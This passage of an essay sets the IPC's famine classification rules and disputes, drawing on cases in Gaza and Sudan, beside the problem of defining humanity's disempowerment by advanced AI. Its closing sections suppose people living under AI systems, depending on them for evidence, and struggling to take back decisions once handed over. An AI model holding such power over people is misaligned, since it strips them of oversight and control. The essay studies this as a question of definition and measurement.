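WFP's *New guidelines to enhance food insecurity and malnutrition analysis* (2019) reports that experts from 15 organisations agreed on the current version of the IPC's manual. The IPC's partners include United Nations agencies, the European Commission's research centre and charities such as Oxfam and Save the Children. If a country's analysis points to a famine, the case goes to a Famine Review Committee. In 2025, famines were confirmed under the IPC's system in parts of both Gaza and Sudan. According to PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026), this was the first time the annual food crisis report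 had recorded two famines in one year.

Critics quoted in Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul* say that the numerical thresholds for famine were designed for rural Africa, and that mass starvation in richer or more urban places can go unclassified until it is too late. They propose looking at earlier signs, such as falling birth weights or a sudden rise in deaths in one age group. An earlier alarm would save lives when it was right, but it would also be wrong more often, so the choice of threshold depends partly on how people weigh a false alarm against a late one.

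Grading areas instead of people can also give odd results. In May 2026 the IPC (2026) reported that food security had improved in El Fasher and Kadugli, two Sudanese towns previously classified as in famine. This was mainly because the starving people had moved to places where they had somewhat better access to food. People who accept the new figures can still disagree about how much of the improvement to call progress.

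The hardest disputes are about evidence. The same analysis warned that conditions in some isolated parts of Sudan were dire and probably under-reported, because fighting had limited the data. Critics add that people sometimes manipulate the figures and that the system is vulnerable to political pressure. An army can make a famine in a town much harder to confirm by keeping surveyors out.

In 2019 the IPC added a "Famine Likely" category to warn of potential famines, along with fuller rules for places that aid workers can barely reach. The category partly follows Jeffrey's advice, because officials can report a degree of confidence and let donors decide whether it is enough. But analysts still have to decide when the evidence justifies "likely".

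The IPC's definition of famine is strict enough to exclude some severe suffering, as events in Sudan in October 2026 show. Acute malnutrition among children had already passed the famine threshold in two camps in South Darfur, according to IRC's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks*. Yet the IPC's alert that month warned only of a "growing risk of famine" in parts of the wider region (allAfrica, 2026). Passing one threshold is not enough for the IPC to classify a famine. Someone who thinks the camps were already in famine, in the ordinary sense of the word, isn't misinformed about the malnutrition figures.

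### What disempowerment lacks

The people who defined famine could argue about where to put the thresholds without first arguing about whether starvation was a loss, because hardly anyone's idea of a good society includes starving children. Anyone defining disempowerment would lack that shared starting point, as Omar and Vera do in the comfortable case.

The drafters also shared a purpose, which was to tell aid agencies where to send food and how urgently. People who ask about disempowerment may want to ban advanced AI, regulate it, bet on it or build it, and these purposes call for different criteria.

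Hunger is also easier to measure than disempowerment. Surveyors can weigh children and count graves, but they have no comparable way to measure influence over a law. And because famines have happened repeatedly, experts could learn from their mistakes and publish revised manuals in 2012 and 2019. A permanent disempowerment of humanity could happen only once, so nobody would be able to use a manual revised after it.

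Finally, the experts who review a possible famine are usually not starving themselves, but anyone judging whether humanity had lost its power would be living under the AI systems in question and might depend on them for evidence.

Researchers could partly make up for this by starting with smaller cases, as the IPC does by classifying particular areas. They could record what happens when a city or a government department hands decisions to AI systems and later tries to take them back. After 50 such attempts, they would know much more about which rights to override still work in practice, and they could revise the no-override criterion. But Omar could accept all their findings and still see no reason to call the comfortable case disempowerment.
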